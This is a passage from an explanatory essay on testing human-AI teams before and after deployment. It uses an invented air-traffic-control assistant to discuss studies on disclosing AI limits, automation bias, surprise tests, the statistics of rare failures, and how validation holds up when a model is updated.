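The rule was much harder to learn when it was unreliable in both directions. In one version, Marvin was wrong 85% of the time when the rule applied and 15% of the time when it didn't, and the share of workers who made the best choice stayed close to half. The pay may be part of the reason. When the rule didn't apply, accepting earned an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, so a worker who kept pressing the button instead lost very little. The researchers also discarded the weakest quarter of the workers, so a full sample would have done worse. The plough limit is closer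 to the kind workers can learn, since the assistant in that example is wrong only 2% of the time in other conditions.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested the effect of telling people where an AI performs poorly. They recruited 225 online workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Each worker labelled 30 items alone, with an AI, or with an AI and descriptions of its weak spots. The simulated AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only 2 of 5 items in one weak group and 1 of 5 in another. Workers given the descriptions saw a message such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" when an item came from a weak group.

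People who had the AI and the descriptions did significantly better than people without AI on reviews (by about 14 percentage points) and on birds (about 8 points), but not on satellite images. Their overall performance did not differ significantly in any task from that of people who had the AI but no descriptions, which is the comparison that tests whether disclosure helps. With 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

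In the bird task, people could tell one pair of woodpecker species apart by themselves. Those who saw only the AI's answer often accepted its mistakes, while those who also saw the description overrode it. In the reviews task, the descriptions made no significant difference to accuracy on the groups where the AI was weak. Because there are only two possible answers, doing the opposite of an AI that is right 20% of the time would be correct 80% of the time. Participants apparently didn't draw that conclusion, and they couldn't easily judge the reviews themselves. A warning therefore needs to include an action, such as "switch the system off."

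People also seemed to rely more on the AI for items that had no description. This helped in the experiment, where the AI was 95% accurate on those items, but it would do harm in a control tower with an incomplete list of limits. A controller who has a precise warning about ploughs but none about runway inspections may assume the assistant is safe to use during inspections.

Operators who know a limit can sometimes change the situation to avoid it, rather than only accept or reject the AI's output. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a war game in which the AI stopped fighting under certain planted conditions, such as an enemy in the bottom left of the map and an odd number of marines. Players who understood the condition could move their units to draw the enemy elsewhere. Similarly, a controller who knows about the plough limit could ask for the runway to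 be cleared before the morning rush.

### Teaching limits with examples

Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used lessons instead of messages to teach people when to trust the AI. Their software compares people's past decisions with the AI's results, finds groups of cases in which people trusted the AI too much or too little, and uses a language model to describe each group. In each lesson, the trainee tries a case, learns whether she and the AI were right, and then sees the general rule with more examples. At the end, she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

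The main test was to find traffic lights in blurred road images, with 50 online participants in each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| Person alone | 78.5% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% |
| With AI, after lessons | 82.6% |
| With AI and on-screen advice about when to use it | 81.4% |
| With AI, after lessons and with on-screen advice | 79.9% |

Only the lessons alone gave a statistically significant gain over working with the AI untrained. The 81.4% accuracy with on-screen advice may also be a real improvement, but the sample was too small to confirm it. On multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5, the lessons made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 74.4% with them and 75.0% without. Accuracy fell to 69.8% with on-screen advice alone, though this could also be chance. Mozannar and colleagues think GPT-3.5's explanations already showed some of its uncertainty,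 so the lessons had less to add.

Everyone in the study, trained or not, had first read a card much like a model card. The team still did no better than the person or the AI alone on the road images. This may be because the card gave the AI's accuracy by the number of traffic lights in the image: 62% for one to four and 86% for none. Someone who is trying to find out whether there is a traffic light can't use those figures. An accuracy figure for a group of cases helps an operator only if she can recognise the group before she knows the answer.

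The result gives modest support for asking, as HAIKU does, whether operators have seen wrong advice in training, but it also shows why that question is too loose. Mozannar and colleagues also tested lessons that left out the general rules and used groups found by a different method. Accuracy with those lessons was 80.4%, not significantly better than with no lessons.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

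Ben Green doubts that better information can make human oversight of algorithms work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for people to supervise algorithms, such as risk scores in criminal courts. These policies assume that people can recognise and correct a bad recommendation. Green argues from experiments that people mostly can't. They follow wrong advice and override good advice, and neither explanations nor training reliably helps.

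His second step is that if oversight doesn't work but everyone believes it does, an agency can adopt a flawed system and point to the human in charge as the safeguard. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on that person, who had little chance of preventing it, rather than on the agency or the supplier. A controller with 20 seconds to veto a sequence would be in this position.

The experiments since 2022 only partly support the first step. People corrected the AI on woodpeckers and traffic lights, but their ability to do so depends on whether they can do the task themselves and recognise the cases where the AI is weak.

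Defenders of oversight can also object that nearly all of these experiments measure average accuracy, which weights every error equally. Suppose a controller replaces 19 good sequences with slightly slower ones and stops one that would have put two aircraft on the runway together. She has lowered the average, even though preventing that conflict matters more than the delays. Comparing the team with the AI alone is also irrelevant where nobody would allow the AI to run the runway by itself. The relevant comparison in that case is with the controller alone, and adding AI improves on her performance on average.

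This is a good objection, but it needs evidence that operators catch rare, dangerous errors. Green could reply that these are the errors a person is least likely to catch after months of good advice. Short accuracy experiments can't settle the question.

Green's proposal is less radical than his diagnosis. He would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm. Defenders of oversight who accept whole-team testing have little reason to object to this. Green seems right that anyone who claims a person will catch the errors should have to prove it, but the evidence doesn't support a general claim that people can't catch them.

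### Professionals and longer use

Most of the people in these experiments were online volunteers who did an unfamiliar task for a few dollars. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems, which found that most took place in laboratories. Professionals know the task, which should help. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people recruited on crowdwork sites gained less from AI than others did, but the 2024 analysis found no significant difference by type of participant.

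Expertise only partly protects against wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the rating was right, radiologists at every experience level chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose the correct category in 20% of cases and the most experienced in 46%. The study shows how much wrong suggestions sway experts, but not whether disclosing the AI's weaknesses would have helped, because the radiologists weren't told about them.

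*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports a field experiment with 758 management consultants. It included one task deliberately chosen to be beyond what GPT-4 could do reliably. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those given only GPT-4 and 60% of those also given an overview of how to use it well. The overview did not cover this particular limit. The result is worrying for employers who use general AI training to reduce over-reliance.

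There is even less evidence on months of use. Vaccaro and colleagues say their 2026 estimates don't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. Over time, an operator may check less as good advice accumulates, but she may also come to trust the AI less. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite research in which trust in AI teammates tended to decline, because people had expected too much at first.

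Operators may also lose the skill they need to act on a warning. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may account for some of the drop. If the effect is real, an instruction to switch the system off and sequence by hand becomes less useful the longer a controller goes without practice.

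### What a requirement would have to measure

A requirement should measure what operators do, because their attitudes are a poor substitute. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes over-reliance, which it treats as a behaviour, from trust. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) likewise sorts experiments by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. A controller can become more sceptical of an AI assistant after a warning and still let its next sequence take effect. Beliefs about an assistant are also hard to elicit. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reviewed 88 studies that tried to do so and found no common concept or method.

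Operators' rate of agreement with the system is the easiest behaviour to record, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* warns that high agreement may be mere compliance. Testers need to measure separately how often operators accept right proposals and how often they accept wrong ones, both inside and outside the operating domain, which gives four figures.

In an invented trial, three groups of controllers each see 500 proposals from an assistant, and testers plant extra errors among them. Snow clearance is outside the assistant's domain, but testers leave it running during snow clearance to see what happens. The first group gets no statement of the assistant's limits. The second gets a specific statement and practice cases. The third gets only a general warning that the assistant can be wrong.

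| Proposals | Number | Accepted, no statement | Accepted, specific limit | Accepted, general warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain, right | 360 | 353 (98%) | 353 (98%) | 300 (83%) |
| Inside the domain, wrong | 40 | 32 (80%) | 32 (80%) | 26 (65%) |
| Outside the domain, right | 50 | 49 (98%) | 10 (20%) | 42 (84%) |
| Outside the domain, wrong | 50 | 40 (80%) | 5 (10%) | 32 (64%) |
| All | 500 | 474 (95%) | 400 (80%) | 400 (80%) |

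The second and third groups have the same agreement rate, and only the separate rows show that they behave quite differently. The second group learned the limit and, as instructed, rejects nearly everything during snow clearance, including 40 correct proposals. The third group became suspicious of all proposals but still accepts most of the errors outside the domain.

Because testers planted extra errors, they have to apply these rates to the mix of cases in normal service. Suppose 950 of 1,000 proposals fall inside the domain, of which 2% are wrong, and 50 fall outside, of which half are wrong. Suppose also that controllers make errors in 3% of the cases they reject and sequence by hand. Rejecting a correct proposal would then usually do no harm, unlike in the first example. The first group would let through or create about 36 bad sequences, the second 20 and the third 34. The third group,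 which received the general warning, would therefore have only two fewer bad sequences than the first, but would sequence 175 cases by hand instead of 27.

The second group's 80% in the second row shows that the specific limit did not help with errors inside the domain, which now make up most of the remaining errors. A supplier who reported only the improvement during snow clearance would leave this out.

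Such a trial needs real operators, and enough of them. Kulveit and colleagues accept simulated users for early screening but want real participants for systems close to deployment, because current simulations probably underrepresent fatigue, bias and the variety of real people. Even if the decisions on the 50 wrong proposals outside the domain were independent, 5 acceptances would be compatible with a true acceptance rate of about 4% to 21%, and repeated decisions by the same few controllers would widen that range.

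Testers should fill in the same table again after some months of service, planting errors only as often as real ones occur. If controllers at first accepted 10% of wrong proposals during snow clearance and now accept 40%, they have stopped acting on the limit, even if they can all still state it.

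## Whether edge cases can be found before deployment

In the invented example, the controller can act on the plough limit only because the supplier found it by replaying traffic from two winters. A supplier with only summer recordings would have sold the same assistant without the warning. Everyone agrees that suppliers should look harder than that, but there is disagreement over whether some dangerous cases will stay hidden until the system is in service, however hard suppliers look.

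### Why some cases may stay hidden

The argument that edge cases cannot all be found before deployment comes mainly from resilience engineering, the study of how people and equipment cope with disruption. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, argues that every system can handle only a limited range of conditions, because its resources are finite and its surroundings change. He calls a system *brittle* if its performance collapses when events push it past that range. He describes such events as a "model surprise", meaning that they contradict the designers' picture of the system and are not just improbable.

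A model that includes snow can account for a snowstorm that comes once in 50 years, and more weather records would improve the estimate of its frequency. The plough problem didn't fit the model because it came from the effect of snow clearance on traffic. More weather records might not have revealed it to an engineer who modelled weather and traffic separately.

The National Academies make the same argument about human-AI teams. Their committee describes off-normal events as rare and often caused by subtle interactions that nobody anticipated. One of its examples is a Tesla whose software classified the moon as a stoplight. The moon is a common sight, but not an obvious thing to include in a list of road hazards.

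Woods adds that the boundary keeps moving and that organisations overestimate how far away it is, partly because their staff compensate for weaknesses. If controllers correct occasional bad sequences without recording them, the errors don't appear in the winter's records, and managers conclude that the assistant copes with snow. The airport may then schedule more flights, leaving controllers too little spare attention to keep making those corrections. Any trial held before the new timetable would have tested the team when it had more time to think.

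In slides published by the FAA (2022), Woods distinguishes robustness, the ability to handle disruptions that engineers have modelled well, from *graceful extensibility*, the ability to stretch performance near and beyond the boundary. More test cases can make a system more robust, but they don't show what the team will do in a situation none of them covered.

In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods complains that people have played down brittleness since he first raised it in 1987, always on the promise that the next technical advance would remove it. That history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the next advance will fail too. Some of the evidence for his view also supports better testing. The National Academies cite a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable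 in clinics in Thailand, for reasons that researchers discovered only on site. A few weeks of testing in one clinic before the launch would probably have revealed most of them.

### How to build a surprise test

The National Academies expect users to discover problems after deployment no matter what the developer does. They still want more testing, both to reduce the number of surprises and to find out how easily people detect unexpected behaviour and how quickly support staff can contain it.

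A surprise test puts trained operators into a realistic session and introduces a problem without warning. The hazard analysis by Larwood and colleagues suggests some problems to introduce in a control tower: a recommended order that keeps changing, one that makes no sense to the controller, and one that takes her too long to understand. Testers should also include problems that are harder to notice, such as wrong advice that looks plausible, an assistant that fails without an error message, and a display that loses part of its information.

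The usual measure is *out-of-the-loop recovery time*, which is how long someone needs to take back a task they have left to automation. As with the veto, testers should time noticing and reacting separately. Detection time runs from the start of the fault to the first sign that the controller doubts what she sees, such as a check of the radar or a call to a pilot. Recovery time runs from then until the landing order is safe again.

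In an invented trial, 21 controllers each meet three surprises, spread over several weeks of otherwise normal sessions.

| Surprise | Controllers who noticed | Median detection time | Median recovery time | Time available | Controllers who were in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant freezes but still shows its last order | 19 | 25 s | 40 s | 120 s | 18 |
| A faulty speed reading produces a plausible wrong order | 11 | 70 s | 35 s | 90 s | 4 |
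| The radar display loses the aircraft labels | 21 | 5 s | 90 s | 120 s | 17 |

The medians include only controllers who noticed the problem, so they overstate the team's performance in the second row, where ten people never noticed it. The last column is the fairest summary. To deal with the wrong order, controllers need something that makes the error easier to see, such as the plot of runway times described earlier. Everyone noticed the missing labels immediately, so in that case the airport needs a faster way to work without them.

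After one surprise, controllers watch for the next. Testers can therefore rotate the order so that each surprise comes first for seven controllers, then compare results on first surprises with results on later ones. If controllers do much better on their second and third surprises, the overall figures overstate how well they would do in normal service.

Testers can also increase the load until the team stops coping. Suppose they test four traffic levels, from 30 to 45 movements an hour. As traffic rises, the team gets 99%, 99%, 98% and 70% of sequences right with one version of the assistant, and 94%, 92%, 90% and 88% with another. The first version has the better average, 91.5% against 91%, but it is brittle, and an airport that expects its traffic to grow should probably buy the second.

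One objection is that the testers thought of these surprises themselves, so only the controllers are surprised. Woods answers that practice with one anomaly builds general skills for handling the next, even a quite different one. That may be true of skills such as coordinating with colleagues. In the invented trial, though, controllers who handled missing labels well were poor at spotting a plausible wrong order, and the same could easily happen in a real trial. A test therefore supports claims mainly about surprises similar to the ones it included.

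It helps if people outside the design team choose the faults, a practice known as *red teaming*. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, criticise current AI red teams for focusing mostly on flaws in the model and neglecting how the model, its users and their surroundings interact. They want red teaming to start when somebody first proposes the system, with questions such as whether the job needs AI at all. They also concede that testing before deployment cannot anticipate every problem.

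### Nurses with misleading predictions

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports an experiment close to this design. The main rule of its method, *Joint Activity Testing*, is to test people with the AI when it performs well, when it is mediocre and when it fails, and to keep the results for each case separate.

The participants, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about the patient. They worked without AI, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with notes that highlighted relevant data, or with both. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

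The algorithm had trouble with some cases that nurses handled easily on their own. When the nurses saw its predictions for those cases, they rated emergencies as routine and routine cases as emergencies. The highlighted data didn't help much, even when it contradicted the prediction. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said that it overwhelmed any effect of the notes.

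These are large effects in a large sample, but most participants were undergraduates, and ratings of past cases don't provide detection or recovery times. The researchers were also testing their own method. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review that predates the nurse experiment, called their work promising but not yet definitive.

Morey and colleagues conclude that all tests miss vulnerabilities and that patches can create new ones, so evaluations should concentrate on helping people recognise and recover from unexpected failures. They accept patches but object to relying on them alone. However, their own experiment found an important failure without putting any patient at risk, which is some evidence against the view that testing can't find such failures. They also report that every one of their tests has revealed significant vulnerabilities. This is a strong argument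 for testing people and software together, but it doesn't show how many vulnerabilities such tests miss.

### How many clean encounters a claim needs

Even for a hazard that testers have identified, a low failure rate is expensive to prove. Suppose controllers and the assistant handle a certain kind of emergency *n* times without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the formula used earlier for 15 participants. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance:

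(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

To claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 encounters without a failure, such as 20 encounters for each of 150 controllers. If one failure occurs, they need about 4,700 encounters in total to support the same claim.

These totals are too low because 20 encounters with one controller are not independent. Someone who misreads a display once is likely to misread it again. A common approximation divides the number of encounters by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number per person and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same person. With 20 encounters each and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is

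1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9,

so 3,000 encounters are worth about 1,030, and the upper bound is closer to 1 in 345. To get back to 1 in 1,000, the trial needs about 435 controllers. In the extreme case, where each controller either always fails or never does, 150 controllers provide only 150 results, and the bound is 2%.

### Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. US drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars are no worse, a developer would need

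3 / 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. That is the best case, since it assumes no deaths at all. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove a car safe before its release.

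*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who defends the calculation's conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving. He notes, however, that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes.

Ten years later, Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, has nearly reached the famous number. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had on the same streets. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, independently found 81% fewer, based on 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. Kalra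 and Paddock had expected a few million miles to be enough for a claim about injuries, so this part of the evidence is fairly solid.

Waymo still can't make the corresponding claim about deaths. According to Clubic, it doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. *Data*, a news report on the company's record in Phoenix, says that a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit him. This death may reveal nothing about Waymo's software, but it counts in the comparison because the human benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the required mileage rises from 275 million to about 435 million.

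Waymo collected most of the fleet data while carrying passengers, so the data don't overturn Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about what a developer could prove before release.

The data are also weak evidence about rare conditions. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out that the comparison leaves out motorways and comes from cities with practically no snow. Even for the conditions covered, an average can hide poor results in one place. In the IIHS study, Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers, but in Austin it was 4% above. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Philip Koopman, the safety engineer behind UL 4600, criticises such totals as possible publicity that plays down edge cases. IIHS president David Harkey adds that current data collection isn't good enough for continuous monitoring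 as fleets expand.

In May 2026, Waymo paused its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars deal with roadworks. Federal records showed no Waymo incidents in Phoenix connected with motorway roadworks. The pause could support Woods's view, since years of testing had not settled such an ordinary hazard before the service opened. Someone who trusts testing could reply that the company reacted before the problem appeared in Phoenix's crash statistics. The case is weak evidence about human-AI teams either way, because these cars have no driver who might have noticed the problem or made it worse.

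### Simulation and automated search

GlobalSpec reported that RAND suggested supplementing road tests with simulators, mathematical models, accelerated tests, scenario tests and pilot studies. Supporters of this approach say testers needn't wait for a rare event if they can create it. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) adds that developers can deal with risks more cheaply and thoroughly if they find them before deployment.

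*Importance sampling* makes rare events common in a simulation and then corrects for this in the result. Suppose a fault in the radar feed corrupts aircraft speeds once in 10,000 sequences, and one time in 20 the team then lets two aircraft get too close. The combined rate is 5 in a million. Simulating ordinary traffic, testers would need about 10 million sequences to see 50 such failures. If they corrupt the feed in half of all runs instead, 2,000 runs will produce about 50. Each failure gets a weight equal to the fault's real frequency divided by its frequency in the test, or 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is therefore

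50 × 0.0002 / 2,000 = 0.000005,

which is 5 in a million again.

The same idea reduces the amount of testing that real controllers have to do. If a fault occurs in at most 1 in 100 sequences, and testers want the fault to occur and the team to fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000, they only have to show that the team fails in fewer than 1 in 10 encounters with the fault. By the 3/*n* rule, that takes about 30 encounters without a failure, rather than 3,000.

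Importance sampling gives an accurate estimate only if testers know how often the fault really occurs. If they assume the feed fails once in 10,000 sequences but it really fails once in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low. A fault that nobody has programmed into the simulator never occurs there, so it adds nothing to the estimate. Importance sampling therefore works well for the problem Kalra and Paddock describe, that faults are rare, but does little for the one Woods describes, that some faults are not anticipated.

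*Automated failure search* comes closer to answering Woods. A program varies the wind, the timing of arrivals and the sensor errors, scores each run by how close any two aircraft came, and keeps adjusting the conditions that brought them closer. It can find combinations that engineers might not think of, such as a gust that arrives four seconds after a near-tie between two landing orders. Thirty failures in 5,000 runs don't imply a failure rate of 0.6%, because the program searches specifically for failures. All thirty may also have the same cause. Unless the score penalises improbable events, the search may settle on absurd cases, such as five pilots making mistakes at once. It can also only combine conditions that the simulator already includes, so it can't find a failure involving a plough if the simulator has none. For this reason, the National Academies warn that a testbed without elements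 of real-world uncertainty will miss something critical.

The simulated operator is usually the weakest part of an automated search for edge cases in human-AI teams. A programmer might build one from records of how well nurses judge cases on their own. In the experiment by Morey and colleagues, such a simulated nurse would have caught the algorithm's errors in the easy cases, where real nurses followed the misleading prediction. The search would then have missed the most dangerous cases and might have reported others that real nurses handle well. Simulated operators need data from people who were using the AI, and testers would have to collect that data again after a redesign because people would behave differently.

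Incidents in service can reveal edge cases that were missed before deployment. The National Academies want every AI system to have a repository where users and supervisors record erroneous, unusual and unexpected behaviour, and want somebody to analyse the entries regularly. Woods describes operators of large digital services who review each small failure to learn from it, without blaming anyone. A tower could turn every entry into a simulator scenario. People can report only what they noticed, but Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, which might reveal some of what went unnoticed.

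### Evidence that would settle the question

If testing can find nearly all edge cases, most failures in service should match something the testers had tried or at least listed, but if Woods is right, a substantial share should not. Crash rates such as Waymo's aren't enough to tell which view is correct, because they don't link each crash to earlier tests.

A supplier could keep its test set and compare later failures with it. For example, ten towers might report 40 different kinds of failure in their first year with the assistant.

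| Closest match before deployment | Kinds of failure | Likely reason that testing didn't prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A case in the test set | 14 | Too few runs, or the supplier accepted the risk |
| Listed conditions in an untested combination | 18 | Gaps in coverage |
| Nothing on the list | 8 | Nobody had thought of the condition |

The tests had contained 14 of the 40 kinds of failure seen in the field, or 35%. This share is misleading unless the supplier also publishes the failures it found and fixed, which can't appear in the table because they no longer happen. If the tests had also exposed 160 kinds that the supplier then fixed, testers would have found 174 of 200 kinds, or 87%, and more thorough coverage could have raised this to 96%. The supplier should also write the rules for a match in advance, because it may otherwise be tempted to claim afterwards that "snow" on the list had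 covered the ploughs.

The severity of the remaining 4% also matters. Eight delays would be tolerable, but one runway collision would not, and an unlisted failure may be worse than average because nobody has prepared for it. Surprise tests are most useful for such failures, even if one believes that testers can find nearly all the others.

Suppliers can also estimate how much is still undiscovered. I. J. Good developed a method, from an idea of Alan Turing's, that counts the kinds of event seen exactly once. If a tower has recorded 200 failures, and 30 were of a kind seen only once, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is roughly 30/200, or 15%. If the figure falls to 2% after another year, the list is nearly complete for the way that tower now works. If it stays near 15%, new kinds of failure are appearing as fast as before, as Woods would expect. The estimate assumes that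 conditions stay the same, so a new timetable or a new version of the assistant would make it unreliable.

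## Whether a validation still holds when the system changes or is general-purpose

A new timetable or a new version of the assistant can also make the original team trial out of date. A validation covers one version of the system, used by certain operators under the conditions at the time, and all of these change once the system is in service.

*Drift*, a gradual change in the data the system receives, is harder to notice than an update because nobody has to install it. For example, if an airline replaces its small aircraft with large ones, the tower assistant has to sequence a different mix of traffic and may make more errors, even though its software hasn't changed.

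Operators change too. Suppose that after a year the controller in the first example accepts 95% of wrong proposals instead of 80%, and spoils only 0.5% of right ones instead of 2%. With the same assistant, 1,000 proposals now lead to

50 × 0.95 + 950 × 0.005 = 52 bad sequences,

compared with 59 before. An airport that tracked only the total would conclude that the team had improved. But the controller now lets through about 48 of the assistant's errors instead of 40, and if those are more dangerous than her own, the runway is less safe.

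### When a more accurate model makes the team worse

Operators learn where a system fails, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues found that a more accurate version of an AI could lower the team's performance if it made errors where people had learned to trust the old version. They also found that ordinary retraining introduced new errors of this kind in models that predicted reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk.

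In the snow-clearance example, the controller knows the assistant is unreliable while ploughs are on the runway, so she sequences those 60 cases by hand, with her usual 3% error rate. The supplier then installs an update.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals during snow clearance (of 60) | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong proposals at other times (of 940) | 20 | 35 |
| All wrong proposals (of 1,000) | 50 | 40 |
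| Bad sequences produced by the team | 36 | 48 |

The assistant's accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, but the team produces about a third more bad sequences, because the update fixed errors that the controller was already avoiding and added others that she doesn't expect. Suppose 25 of the new version's errors fall among 50 proposals made just after the runway changes direction, and the old version got all 25 right. If the supplier tells the controller about this and she also sequences those 50 by hand, the total drops to about 29 bad sequences, so the better model helps once she knows its new limits.

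Bansal and colleagues measure the *compatibility* of an update as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Here that is 925 of 950, or 97.4%. An update that only removed old errors would score 100%. The score is the same whether the 25 new errors are scattered at random or all occur in one condition, but the controller can learn to avoid them only if they occur in one condition. A supplier should therefore report both the score and a list of new errors by condition.

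Developers can also penalise new errors during training, as Bansal and colleagues propose. This can reduce accuracy, but may be worthwhile where operators have no time to relearn the system's weaknesses after every update.

### What triggers a new test

Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 requires the programme manager to write the criteria for new operational tests after the system enters service, and doesn't set a trigger of its own. The test strategy must list the measures that testers will need to repeat as the system evolves, for example after it gets a new sensor or data feed. It must also include a plan for monitoring changes in the design or environment that may call for more testing. Test organisations have to make it possible to detect data drift promptly and support ways to return to an earlier version if problems arise.

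These provisions cover updates and drift fairly well, but not changes in operators' habits. A programme manager could add a criterion for that, but also has a budget and schedule to keep. It would therefore be sensible for testers and programme managers to agree on the criteria before the system enters service.

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can get some future changes approved in advance. Congress gave the FDA this power in 2022, and the agency finished its guidance for AI-enabled software in December 2024. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device's intended use stays the same.

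The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications.

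An update like the one in the example could pass under any of these rules without a new trial with operators. A programme manager might have set the trigger at a drop in accuracy, but accuracy rose. A manufacturer's plan might require only that overall accuracy does not fall. An AI Act provider might have planned regular retraining from the start. Approval in advance is reasonable for small improvements, which would otherwise wait months for a review. But the plan needs a criterion for each important condition. If the new version is clearly worse in any of them, operators should get a revised statement of limits and show in a short trial that they act on it.

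A control tower in Europe would come under different rules. EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to the AI Act's section on requirements for high-risk systems, and the rule on substantial modification is elsewhere in the Act. However, Regulation 2017/373, the EU's existing rule on air traffic services, requires a safety assessment whenever a provider changes its "functional system", which includes people and procedures as well as equipment. This suits a human-AI team better because a new staffing plan can trigger an assessment, as new software can. It still wouldn't cover a controller who gradually stops checking, because nobody plans that change.

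### Systems without a narrow task

Validation shows that a team can do a particular job, so testers need to know what the job is. A controller might use a language model to summarise weather reports, draft messages and suggest landing orders. To support a claim that the team fails less than 5% of the time at one of these tasks, testers need about 59 independent encounters without a failure. For 20 tasks, they need about 1,180. Controllers may also start using the model after the trial for tasks that it didn't test.

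The Pentagon's manual still excluded generative AI and reinforcement learning in July 2026. By then, the department's generative AI portal had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

Much of that may be office work, which doesn't need the same testing as a weapon. But *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a War on the Rocks commentary, describes a campaign in which US Central Command used the language model Claude, through a targeting system, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in 24 hours. At about one every 86 seconds, there is little time to check each target unless many people share the work.

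The same commentary describes a January 2026 Pentagon strategy that requires adopting frontier models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. The months-long trial described earlier, with six controllers working 60 shifts each, wouldn't fit into 30 days. Three times as many controllers could work the same total number of shifts in that time, but testers wouldn't see habits form over months.

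*Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reported in March that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, was looking for a faster method, a test system that could assess new models continuously as developers release them. The system should compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, measure workload, and simulate stress and failing networks. This is close to what a frequently updated human-AI team needs. But the unit was still asking suppliers for such a system, and having one would not determine how many operators must take part in a test or what result is good enough.

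Europe's aviation proposal has a similar gap. According to Unmanned Airspace, it covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and EASA plans to add reinforcement learning and generative AI later.

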